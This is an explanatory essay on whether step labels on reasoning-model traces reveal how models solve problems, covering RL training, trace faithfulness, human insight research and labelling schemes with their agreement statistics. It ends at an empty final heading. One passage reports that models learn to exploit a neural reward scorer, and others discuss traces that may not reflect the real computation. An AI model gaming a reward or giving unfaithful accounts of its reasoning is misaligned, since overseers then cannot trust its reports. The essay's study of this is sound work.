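# Whether step-level labels of reasoning can reveal how language models solve problems

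## What is a reasoning step, and what could a label on it reveal?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Researchers who want to know how such models solve problems often cut the trace into steps and sort the steps by kind. One sentence lays out a plan, the next does some arithmetic, a later one checks the arithmetic, and occasionally a sentence contains an idea that makes the whole problem much easier. The kind assigned to a step is its step label. People can assign labels by hand, but the trace for a hard problem can run to many pages, so researchers often use another language model, called a judge model, instead.

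How much a label can reveal depends on how the model produced the reasoning trace. Pupils mostly write down what they are doing as they do it, so a teacher has good grounds for reading their rough working as a record of how they solved the problem. A language model produces its trace differently, so we can't assume that a labelled trace is the same kind of record.

### How a language model writes

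A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Raschka, in *autoregressive text generation*, illustrates one round with the prompt "Every effort moves you". The network processes the whole prompt and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, such as a comma, and appends it to the prompt. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the loop continues until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

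The software can either always take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can lead to a different trace each time. Researchers use this to stop a trace at some point and sample new continuations from there, called rollouts, to see how they end.

Every token a language model writes goes back in as input, so the model can use earlier text in later computation. Once it has written "64 + 32 = 96", it can read the 96 from the text instead of computing it again. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written intermediate steps as a kind of external memory. The model needs this memory because the signal for each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence before it must produce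 the next token. Writing down intermediate results is a way around this limit.

The written steps don't contain all of the model's work. Pan and colleagues separate explicit reasoning, which appears in the text, from implicit reasoning, in which the network combines several pieces of information in its hidden activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and outputs only the result. A single trace can contain both. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Thought Anchors* that each token depends on all the tokens before it, which makes the computation behind a long trace hard to break into parts.

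A language model generates a phrase such as "let me check that" by the same process as the rest of its text. The text that follows may be a real check or may only look like one.

### How training makes a reasoning model

Written-out working began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that researchers found in 2022 that ordinary language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt asked them to think step by step. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained to produce such working without that prompt. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

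OpenAI gave few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave many more. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training procedure for a model named R1-Zero. For each training question, the model writes 16 outputs, each with its own trace and answer. The model has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so a program can find it and compare it with the known answer.

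Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are correct. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each output's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

score = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

A correct output therefore scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the network's parameters to make correct outputs more probable and wrong ones less probable.

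The score applies to the whole output, so training encourages everything in a correct output, including irrelevant text and mistakes the model later repaired. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this kind of training as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer. Training also discourages the whole of an argument that is correct until its last line. The answer check can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes answer matching as simple but brittle, because the program may not recognise the form in which a model writes a correct answer.

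Guo and colleagues left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. They wanted to see what patterns it would develop on its own.

Training sometimes rewards more than the final answer. R1-Zero's training also rewarded it for enclosing its working in the right tags, which is a matter of layout, not content. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers first trained its successor, R1, on thousands of examples of working in a conversational, human-like style. They then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. Some of the human tone of R1's traces therefore comes from examples chosen for that tone. Other developers use process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. Guo and colleagues decided against these for reasoning tasks because they had observed that models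 learn to exploit a neural network that assigns the scores.

So the usual training favours text that helps the model reach correct answers, or at least doesn't hinder it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that this training offers "no guarantees of trace correctness". It also doesn't directly reward a trace for describing how the network reached the answer. A trace might still do so if the model gets the answer right because it writes down its real intermediate results. Finding out whether this happens takes evidence beyond the training procedure.

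### The computation, the trace, the write-up and the other attempts

When people speak of "the model's reasoning" they can mean any of four things.

The computation inside the network is arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers. Nobody can read it directly, but researchers have tools for probing parts of it.

The trace is the text a model produces before its answer. It is readable, at least in principle, but companies often withhold it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, a trace may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay for those tokens and can see how many there were, but OpenAI shows them only a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar policy for the Claude models: no setting returns the raw trace, and a different model writes the summary. Anyone who labels such a summary is labelling the second model's prose.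 DeepSeek's R1 prints its trace in full.

The write-up is the solution or proof that the reader gets at the end. The model generates it after the trace, with the trace as input, but it can leave out false starts, change the order, or present a neater argument than the trace does. Kambhampati and colleagues compare such explanations to the ones people give after the fact, which serve to teach or convince a listener and may reveal little about the earlier thinking.

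Some attempts happen outside the trace. A system can run a model many times on the same problem and keep one result. OpenAI reported o1's scores on a school mathematics competition for a single run, for the most common answer among 64 runs, and for the best of 1,000 runs as ranked by a learned scoring function. For a programming olympiad, its system generated many candidate programs per problem and chose 50 to submit. The trace behind a selected candidate may contain no trial and error, because that happened across runs. Calls to outside tools, such as a search engine or a proof checker, also fall outside the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues separate them from it because a tool call must have a meaning outside the model, or the tool could not act on it.

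### One answer, two solutions

A knockout tournament has 128 players. How many games are played?

Plus' *Winning at Wimbledon solution* (2009), from a popular mathematics magazine, gives two ways to find out. The first round has 64 games, the second 32, and so on down to the final:

64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127

Alternatively, every game has exactly one loser, and every player except the champion loses exactly once. With 128 players there are 127 losers, so there are 127 games.

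Most people would describe the addition as routine and the remark about losers as an insight, in the loose sense of an idea that makes the problem much easier. The advantage of the remark is clearer when the numbers are less convenient. Kun (2011), in *number of games in a tournament*, poses the puzzle with 1,000 players, where a player sits out whenever a round has an odd number. The addition becomes 500 + 250 + 125 + 62 + 31 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, and the solver has to keep track of who sat out. The remark about losers gives 999 at once.

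Suppose a reasoning model answers 127, and its write-up contains the remark about losers. The model may have thought of that argument and used it to count the games. It may instead have added the seven numbers in the trace and included the argument only in the write-up. Or it may have recalled the answer. The puzzle and both its solutions have been on the web for years, so they may well be in the training data, and a model that already has the answer can write either solution. The same doubts apply to a write-up that contains the addition. And if the system took the most common answer among 64 runs, other runs may have used different methods or got the answer wrong.

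Every one of these histories can end in the same few sentences. The text alone does not show which of them took place.

Checking the mathematics doesn't help either, since both solutions are correct. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, separate two assumptions that readers tend to make together, that the trace helped cause the answer and that an outsider can check the trace and reach the same answer. Either can be true without the other. If the model recalled 127 and then wrote out a sound argument, anyone could verify the argument, even though the answer didn't depend on it. Conversely, an answer may depend heavily on working that is too vague or incomplete for anyone else to follow.

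### Three claims that a label can make

Before labeling a step, researchers have to decide where it begins and ends. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut a trace wherever the model leaves a blank line, so a step is roughly a paragraph. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, and other researchers use a key move in a proof. The choice affects any count of labels, even when the text is the same. In a trace that contains both solutions to the tournament puzzle, insight makes up half of the steps if the whole addition is one step, but a seventh if each of the six plus signs marks a separate step.

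Suppose a judge model labels the sentence "every game removes one player" as an insight. At its weakest, the label is a claim about content, meaning that the sentence expresses an idea that makes the problem easier. To support that claim, it is enough to read the sentence, understand the problem, and perhaps check whether other careful readers would choose the same label. We don't need to know how the sentence was produced.

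A stronger reading is that the sentence affected the answer. Du and colleagues define the importance of a step as its advantage, which is the chance of a given outcome just after the step minus the chance just before it. The outcome can be a correct answer or whatever answer the model originally gave, right or wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of rollouts started just before the sentence end in 127, and 95 per cent of those started just after it do. The sentence then has an advantage of 0.35. If the model would have answered 127 every time regardless, the advantage is zero, even though a reader would still see the sentence as just as much of an insight.

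The strongest claim is about process. Here the label means that the network reached 127 by using the idea that each game removes a player, rather than by adding up the rounds or recalling the number. People usually care about this claim when they ask whether a model had an insight. OpenAI also took it for granted when it announced o1 and suggested that a hidden trace could let developers "read the mind" of a model, provided the trace was faithful and legible. A claim about content needs only a legible trace, meaning one that people can read. Legibility cannot establish that a trace is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer.

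Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the term "intermediate tokens" to "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace" because they think the familiar names make it too easy to infer a model's process from the content of its text, before anyone has shown that the text reveals that process. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view in the Quanta Magazine essay, where he describes the company's model as reasoning like a human would. Both sides accept that reasoning models get correct answers to hard problems, but they disagree about what the text is evidence of.

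Claims about a step's effect or the model's process need evidence beyond what supports a claim about the step's content. If ten mathematicians agree that "every game removes one player" is the key idea, we learn something about the sentence and the puzzle, but not whether the model would have answered 127 without that sentence.

An effect on the answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose the sentence does raise the chance of 127. The model may be using the idea in the sentence to count the games. But published solutions tend to give the number 127 shortly after a sentence of that kind, so the words might simply make that number more probable. Rollouts for the 128-player puzzle could show the same increase in either case.

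## What separates an insight from a computation or a search?

Psychologists have studied insight for about a century, mostly with small puzzles, and still disagree about which puzzles require it. In *What makes an insight problem?*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003) note that researchers often choose a puzzle only because an earlier study of insight used it. Computation and search are easier to define, so it helps to define them first.

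### Computation and search

A computation follows a known procedure in which each step fixes the next. Someone who adds up the rounds of a tournament may make a mistake, but never has to choose between ways to continue. Search begins when the solver has to choose and can't tell which choice leads to a solution.

Exhaustive search, or brute force, tries possibilities one after another until one fits or none is left. *Book Review*, an essay on the popular-science book *The Eureka Factor*, gives the example of a Scrabble player with the letters A-E-H-I-P-N-Y-P. The player may suddenly see EPIPHANY or try combinations systematically. Eight letters with one repeated have 20,160 orderings, so a full search is long but finite.

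Pruned search also accounts for every possibility, but it discards whole groups at once. No English word begins with HN, so the player can cross off all 360 orderings that do. In trial and error, the player tries some candidates, drops the ones that fail and may never get to the rest. This often works, but unlike exhaustive or pruned search given enough time, it can't show that a problem has no solution.

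Searching every path can take too long because the number of paths multiplies with each step. A solver with b options at each of d steps has b^d possible paths. With two options per step, there are 1,024 paths after 10 steps and more than a billion after 30.

Chronicle and colleagues counted the possible move sequences in a six-coin puzzle. The coins start in two offset rows of three, and the solver has to form a ring in three moves. Each move slides one coin, without disturbing the others, to a place where it touches exactly two coins. There are 24 legal first moves and 7,426 legal sequences of three moves, only two of which make the ring. Someone moving at random would succeed about 15 times in 100,000 attempts.

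People do much better than that. Chronicle and colleagues argue that people use hill-climbing, which means picking a move that seems to bring the goal closer. Once the solver has given up on the most tempting first moves, this predicts a one-in-nine chance of finding the right first move, then one in three for the second and certainty for the third. The probability of finding all three is one in 27, about 250 times better than chance. Hill-climbing also explains why the puzzle is hard, because the most tempting first moves put a fifth coin on the ring straight away but trap a coin that the solver needs to move later.

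### The mutilated chessboard

Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two squares that share a side. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining squares?

Most people start by laying dominoes. Every attempt fails, but a hundred failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail. A more systematic solver could go through the board row by row, left to right, always covering the first empty square. The squares above it and to its left are already full or missing, so the domino must point right or down. With at most two options for each domino, there are at most 2^31 paths, or about 2.1 billion. On a 4-by-4 board with its corners cut off, the same method gives at most 128 paths. On a 10-by-10 board, the limit is about 560 trillion. Pruning removes many of these paths, for instance whenever a placement strands a single empty square.

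The colouring argument doesn't require placing any dominoes. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists. The argument is the same length for the 10-by-10 board as for the 4-by-4.

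A search can still settle the question. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a tough test for theorem-proving programs. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) describes a later program by Mark Stickel that used 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each direction in which a domino could extend from each square. It took 80.3 seconds at first and 5.3 seconds on a newer machine. The program showed that no covering exists, but it did not produce the simple explanation based on the squares' colours.

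### Insight by content

One way to define an insight is as an idea that restates the problem so that the rest is easy. The colouring argument, for example, turns a question about arranging dominoes into a comparison of 32 with 30.

Similarly, McCarthy defines a solution as creative if it involves concepts that appear neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. Colour seems to qualify, though McCarthy admits that the word "checkerboard" arguably introduces the colours. Most people dismiss them as irrelevant at first.

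The puzzle led to an informal competition for the least creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered a proof that doesn't use the board's colours. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must extend down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number extend into the third, and so on. The number of vertical dominoes is therefore a sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. The same reasoning across the columns makes the number of horizontal dominoes odd. The total must then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

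Winograd called this proof non-creative because it did not use colouring, while McCarthy thought it was surely creative. They agreed on every line of the proof but disagreed about which ideas a solver can be assumed to have already. No one can apply a definition by content until they settle that question, and the answer varies with the audience. McCarthy reports that a one-sentence hint for another of the rival proofs was enough for "a sample of one veterinarian", but other people might need more.

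### Insight by experience

Many psychologists start instead from the sudden "aha" feeling. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) tested whether solvers feel an insight coming.

In the first experiment, 26 volunteers worked on five insight puzzles and five multistep puzzles. In one insight puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to work out when they cover half of it (the answer is day 59). In one multistep puzzle, the solver has to measure exactly 77 ounces of water using containers of 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. Every 15 seconds, the solvers marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer. The second experiment, with 73 students, used school algebra instead of the multistep puzzles. Usable ratings came from 19 people in the first experiment and 39 in the second.

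On algebra problems, the ratings climbed gradually during the last minute. On insight puzzles, they rose little until the answer arrived. The researchers summarised the difference with a correlation called gamma, which would be 1 if every routine problem showed a steeper climb than every insight puzzle, and 0 if neither kind tended to be steeper. The average was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. Leaving ties aside, 0.35 means the algebra problem had the steeper climb in roughly two comparisons out of three, which is a real difference but leaves a large overlap between the two kinds of problem.

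The students also ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they thought they were to solve them. Their rankings predicted success fairly well for algebra (a gamma of 0.40) and hardly at all for insight puzzles (0.08).

Metcalfe and Wiebe concede that they had no well-defined criterion for choosing the insight puzzles. They relied on other people's labels and felt free to leave out puzzles that earlier participants had described as a grind. They propose that future work use the ratings as the criterion, counting a problem as an insight problem for a person if that person's ratings stay flat and then jump.

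More recent work casts doubt on whether the feeling shows how someone reached a solution. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles. In one, which Metcalfe and Wiebe had also used, the solver must turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving three of them. The students wrote down the first move they thought of, tried to solve the puzzle, and then rated how much the solution felt like an "aha" moment. Students whose first move was right gave the highest ratings. If the feeling marks a change in how someone sees the problem, the highest ratings should have come from students who started wrong and recovered. Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some of the students who started right may have changed their view of the puzzle before writing anything down, but they suggest that people infer an "aha" from cues such as pleasure and ease.

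The feeling can also be weak when the idea is good. In *When the solution is on the doorstep*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) gave the mutilated chessboard problem to chess experts, who did better on it than other people but had a weaker "aha". According to *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable*, chess players reported less surprise and suddenness on this puzzle, but more certainty. On a coin puzzle where chess knowledge didn't help, they did not differ from other people.

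### Insight by effect and by cost

Insight could also mean a step after which the chance of success jumps. This can be measured, but it includes steps that contain no idea. In the six-coin puzzle, solvers found the right first move 10 per cent of the time. After a right first move, they found the right second move 33 per cent of the time, and after that they always finished. A correct second move therefore raises the chance of success from a third to certainty. But that move is only a good choice among three promising ones, and a solver could make it by luck. Chronicle and colleagues compared this puzzle with two others and found that it would be the only insight problem of the three if judged by the jump alone, but that it wasn't one by their other criteria.

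Ordinary arithmetic can also produce a jump. Someone adding up the 127 games of a tournament is much more likely to have the right answer after the last addition than before it.

Insight can be distinguished from search by counting the alternatives that the solver tried, but this can misclassify solutions. The count would suggest insight if a person answered the chessboard question after two attempts, and search if they needed two hundred. But the person who made two attempts may have guessed luckily, and the one who made two hundred may then have thought of the colours. It's also hard to count alternatives that someone considered and rejected without writing them down.

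A memorised trick is an insight under some definitions but not others. Suppose a student learned the colouring argument last year and now writes it out. The argument is still an insight by content, and writing it out takes almost no work. But the student already knew the answer, so there is no surprise and no jump in the chance of success.

Guessing a pattern from small cases has some features of an insight but lacks others. A knockout tournament with 2 players has 1 game, one with 4 has 3, and one with 8 has 7. A solver may suddenly notice that the number of games is always one less than the number of players, and answer 127 for 128 players. The guess is correct and takes little work, and it may well come with an "aha". But the solver hasn't restated the problem or explained why the pattern holds.

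The same kind of guess can go wrong. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points, provided no three lines cross at one point inside. Six points give 31 regions, but anyone who "sees" the doubling will predict 32.

### Searching for a new representation

In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied people working on the chessboard puzzle and found that insight involves search, although the two look like opposites when one solver lays dominoes and the other thinks of colours. Simon and Allen Newell had earlier developed the theory that problem solving is a search through possible states of a problem. On Kaplan and Simon's account, solvers of the chessboard also search, but they need to find a better representation, meaning a different way of describing the problem to themselves.

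Chronicle and colleagues single out one rule of thumb from that study, which is to look for features that stay the same across attempts. Whenever a solver places 30 dominoes on the board, they cover 30 squares of each colour, so the two leftover squares always have the same colour. A solver who notices this after several failures has found most of the colouring argument, using evidence that came from trial and error.

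McCarthy's original formulation of the puzzle in logic had no way to express the colours of squares or to count them, so no search among statements in that language could have produced the colouring argument. To find such an idea, a solver has to be able to change the language or start with a richer one.

It's less clear how far the account extends. Chronicle and colleagues report an objection by Knoblich and others that many insight puzzles have no obvious constant feature to notice. In the water lilies puzzle, solvers make hardly any attempts that they could compare.

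### Is insight a special process?

The Gestalt psychologists held that insight involves restructuring, a sudden change in how the solver sees the whole problem. Their successors treat restructuring as a separate process. The opposing view, which Chronicle and colleagues call "business as usual", is that insights come from the same memory and search that people use on any problem.

Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba, who were sceptical of insight, argued in 1981 that if a puzzle is hard only because people lack one key idea, telling them the idea should make it easy. They found that people given the crucial clue often still failed. Metcalfe and Wiebe reply, following Sternberg and Davidson, that a puzzle can require a good deal of other work as well as an insight, so a clue removes only one obstacle. Metcalfe and Wiebe chose puzzles for their second experiment that needed as little of this other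 work as possible.

A working model with no special mechanism for insight is perhaps better support for the sceptics. Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, simulated a puzzle in which people have to fix a candle to a wall with matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and use it as a shelf. Kaplan's program is a network of linked units for objects, roles and actions, and activation spreads between them until one idea is strongest. When the input marked the box as an object separate from the tacks, the program reached a partial solution with its fourth idea. When the input presented the box and tacks as one thing, the program got there with its tenth, and when the input joined them more strongly, it got stuck. People showed the same order of difficulty in an experiment that varied the labels on a picture of the objects. All of them solved the puzzle when every object had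 a label, 85 per cent did with no labels, and 77 per cent did when the only label was "tacks".

However, Kaplan had built every physically possible combination of object and action into the network in advance, including the solutions. The simulation shows how a solver might pick a neglected idea from a list, but someone who thinks of the colours on the chessboard may not have had a list to pick from.

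Those who think insight is special cite evidence that it differs from other problem solving. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that people did worse on insight problems when they had to put their strategies into words, which suggests that they weren't solving them by steps they could easily report. In *Navigating the Garden Path*, Dygert and Jarosz (2026) looked for restructuring outside puzzles by asking students to interpret sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "When the actor performs the play containing profanities runs late and people leave". The reader first takes the play to be what the actor performs, then has to revise that reading. Students who understood such sentences were also better at creative problems, even after the researchers controlled for working memory and general reasoning ability. Understanding the sentences did not predict success on analytic problems.

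That is some evidence for a shared skill at revising a wrong first reading. But Dygert and Jarosz did not measure restructuring directly, and both of their experiments used anagrams as creative problems. Chronicle and colleagues describe a 1996 scheme in which Weisberg does not count anagrams as insight problems, because the solver has to change approach but can keep the same representation of the problem. Weisberg calls a problem "pure" insight if people can solve it only by restructuring, and "hybrid" if trial and error or some other method would also work. Under this scheme, 15 of 24 puzzles that researchers had called insight problems were pure, five were hybrid and four were not insight problems.

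The triangle of ten coins is one of the hybrids. The supposed insight is that the three corner coins rotate around the seven in the middle. When Chronicle and colleagues examined 34 successful solutions, only 24 per cent followed that pattern, while 56 per cent fitted hill-climbing. We therefore can't reliably infer how any one person solved a puzzle from its reputation.

Most theories in both camps accept that solvers sometimes change their representation of a problem. Ohlsson, in *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry*, describes restructuring as a change that ends an impasse by opening new paths for search, which Kaplan and Simon could accept. There is good evidence that such changes happen, but weaker evidence that they require a special mechanism, because ordinary search can account for many of the solutions that people once credited to insight.

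### The step, the solver, or the relation between them

McCarthy hoped to simplify matters by considering only whether a solution is creative, not who solved the problem. But the phrase "general knowledge" still implies a solver, since someone has to have that knowledge. The observation that "each domino covers one black and one white square" is a new approach for a person who ignores the colours of a chessboard, but may be close to obvious to a chess expert. Metcalfe and Wiebe likewise define an insight problem relative to a particular person.

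So whether a step is insightful depends on what the solver already knew and how they were representing the problem. When people call a sentence insightful without mentioning a solver, they are assuming some typical reader. A teacher who calls the colouring argument insightful usually means that it would be an insight for a pupil who had not seen it before.

A solver may have an insight only after solving the problem. Chronicle and colleagues asked people who had just solved a coin puzzle to solve it again. For the ten-coin triangle, 35 of 36 people succeeded, but for the six-coin ring, only 2 of 10 did. The researchers suggest that a single idea, such as rotating the corners, captures the triangle's solution, while the ring's solution is just a list of moves. Many people had apparently solved the triangle without that idea, so they may have recognised it only when they looked back at their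 moves. If they then explain the solution as a rotation, their explanation is correct and contains a real insight, but that insight did not help them find the solution.

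## How are reasoning steps labelled, and what do the labels predict?

Most labelling schemes sort the steps in a reasoning trace by what they seem to do, such as planning, calculating or checking. Researchers cut the trace into steps, choose the categories, have people or a judge model assign them, and measure how much the labellers agree. Most schemes don't label whether a step was new to the model, which is hard to judge because a labeller usually can't tell from the trace what the model already knew.

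### Cutting the trace

*Step-Tagging* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to divide a trace into steps. Researchers can split it at every sentence or every blank line, have the model write a special marker between steps, or ask a model to divide the finished text. Blank lines are convenient because most models produce them, but some models produce so many that a single thought is split into several pieces. Belkhiter and colleagues therefore merge pieces shorter than a minimum length with the text that follows. This minimum is 30, 60 or 100 tokens depending on the model, so a step in one model's trace may be much longer than a step in another's.

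How researchers divide a trace into steps changes the share labelled as insight, even in the short tournament puzzle, and changes it much more when the trace includes casework. Suppose a model has to find the whole numbers n from 1 to 50 for which n² + n is odd. It works out all 50 values and finds that every one is even. It then notes that n² + n equals n(n + 1), a product of two consecutive numbers, one of which must be even. If the casework counts as one step, insight makes up half of the steps. If each value counts as a step, insight makes up one step in 51, or about 2 per cent. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting tokens instead of steps, since the casework then takes up most of the trace however they divide it.

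Counting tokens doesn't solve every problem, because the way a solution is divided into steps can also change the labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, labelled 38 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The solutions contain 915 paragraphs, or 3,087 sentences. A paragraph that checks an answer may contain one sentence that plans the check and three that do arithmetic, so it counts as checking if it is labelled as one step, but mostly as calculation if each sentence is labelled separately. Li and colleagues label both paragraphs and sentences for this reason.

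Some researchers divide reasoning into even smaller steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two, because the first half gives a result and the second half plans a check.

### Choosing the categories

Some step labels record whether a step is correct. The best-known early collection is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. People marked whether each step in a model's solutions was right, and developers use labels like these to train models that score steps. Other labels record what kind of step it is, such as computation or planning. "7 × 8 = 54" is a computational step even though it is wrong, and a plan can be sensible even if the model never carries it out.

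A wrong step also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues had a judge model mark errors in the ReasoningFlow traces and trace the links from each error to the final answer. In the reasoning models' traces, about 80 per cent of the wrong steps had no link to the answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6 per cent were linked to an answer that was still correct, and 14 per cent led to a wrong one. These links come from reading the text, so they show what the written argument relies on, which may differ from what the network used.

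For labels of kind, researchers can start from a theory of how people solve problems. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, developed one from hundreds of hours of recordings of students who thought aloud while they worked on unfamiliar problems. For the SAT solutions, Li and colleagues used seven labels based on it:

- Read: the sentence repeats the question.
- Analyze: it recalls a theory, works out a relationship or introduces a symbol.
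- Plan: it announces the next step.
- Implement: it carries out a plan, for instance by substituting a number.
- Explore: it makes a guess or suggests a possible idea.
- Verify: it judges whether something is correct.
- Monitor: it marks a hesitation or a change of direction, such as "But wait, hold on."

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added an eighth label, Answer, and applied the scheme, renamed ThinkARM, to 15 models.

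Other researchers derive the categories from the traces. For Step-Tagging, Belkhiter and colleagues gave 40 traces to the language model GPT-4o-mini, asked it what types of step they contained, and merged the overlapping suggestions into 13 types. ReasoningFlow has eight labels for steps and 14 for the links between them, such as a link from a claim to the step that starts checking it.

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) go furthest in deriving labels from the text itself. They collected the first three words of every sentence in their traces and kept the 5,464 openings that were common across many traces and subjects. A program then grouped openings with similar meanings into seven clusters, which received names such as Inferring, Hypothesizing and Backtracking. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also groups sentences into clusters, which a language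 model names after reading examples.

ReasonOps annotates a new trace by looking up only how its sentences begin. "Let me think about the losers" has an opening typical of Initiating, while "Wait, let me think about the losers" has one typical of Backtracking, even though both sentences introduce the same idea about the tournament puzzle.

None of these schemes has a label for insight. Under Schoenfeld's categories, both the colouring argument for the chessboard and a sentence that recalls Pythagoras' theorem would probably be labelled Analyze. Researchers who want to separate insight from recall need other labels, such as "creative" and "rudimentary", which some studies of puzzles use.

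### Measuring agreement

If two careful labellers often disagree about a step, its label is weak evidence about the text and even weaker evidence about the model. But the percentage of steps on which they agree can overstate how reliable the labels are when one label is much more common than the others, because two labellers would then often agree by chance.

Suppose two people sort 100 steps into computational and insightful. Each calls 80 of them computational, and they agree on 80 steps. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would say "computational" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the steps and "insightful" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. They would therefore agree on 68 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

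kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The totals imply that both people call 70 steps computational and 10 insightful, and that each calls another 10 steps insightful that the other calls computational. The value is low because they agree on only 10 of the 30 steps that at least one of them calls insightful.

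Chance agreement is lower when there are more labels and no single label is much more common than the others. On a test portion of the SAT sentences, labels from the language model GPT-4.1 matched the human labels for 80.5 per cent of sentences. Chance agreement was about 17 per cent, so kappa was 0.76.

| Scheme | Unit | Labels | Corpus | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenfeld labels on SAT solutions | Sentence (also paragraph) | 7 (3 for paragraphs) | 38 traces, 3,087 sentences | GPT-4.1 and people: kappa 0.76 |
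| ThinkARM | Sentence | 8 | 1,500 responses, 410,991 sentences | GPT-5 and people: kappa 0.83 |
| Step-Tagging | Text between blank lines, with a minimum length | 13 | Traces for 4,000 training problems from each model | Small classifiers and GPT-4o-mini: 89 to 97 per cent on most labels |
| ReasoningFlow | Sentence or part of one | 8, plus 14 for links | 31 traces by hand, 1,260 by model | Two people: alpha 0.89 for steps, 0.92 for links |
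| ReasonOps | Text from one common opening to the next | 7 | 44,662 traces | Judge models and clusters: 70 to 76 per cent |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. The two kappas measure agreement between a judge model and human labels, but they give little information about whether the judge's mistakes favour particular labels, which can bias a count. GPT-4.1 labelled 28 per cent of the SAT test sentences as Verify, while people gave that label to 20 per cent. People had labelled most of the extra sentences as analysis or calculation. Relying on GPT-4.1 alone would overstate the amount of checking by about two fifths.

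Judge models also need definitions of the categories. GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 44 per cent of the SAT paragraphs with a short prompt and on 74 per cent with the researchers' detailed guidebook.

ReasoningFlow reports the agreement between two people who labelled the traces separately, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. One of the researchers had already cut the traces into segments, so the result doesn't show whether two people would cut them in the same places. Even with the same segments, the labellers disagreed about sentences such as "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X", which one called Reasoning and the other Planning.

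For automatic labelling, the researchers' best judge model scored 0.65 out of 1 for finding and naming the links that people had marked. The score was 0.87 in a second check, where people corrected the automatic labels instead of labelling from scratch. The second score may be higher partly because people leave doubtful labels alone when a model has already filled them in.

In ReasonOps, three judge models guessed which of seven clusters a passage came from, using the clusters' names, descriptions and most common openings. They did well compared with random guessing, which would succeed 14 per cent of the time. However, the passages begin with the same sort of openings, so the judges may have matched the wording. Lee and colleagues also chose seven clusters because that number gave the best agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the judges.

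Step-Tagging shows how accuracy can mislead when a label is rare. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and Belkhiter and colleagues trained small classifiers to reproduce them quickly. Context Repetition made up 1.7 per cent of the labels, so a classifier that never used it would be right about 98 per cent of the time. That classifier would score about 0.5 on a measure that gives the rare and common cases equal weight, while the one they trained scored 0.65.

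### Predicting a correct answer

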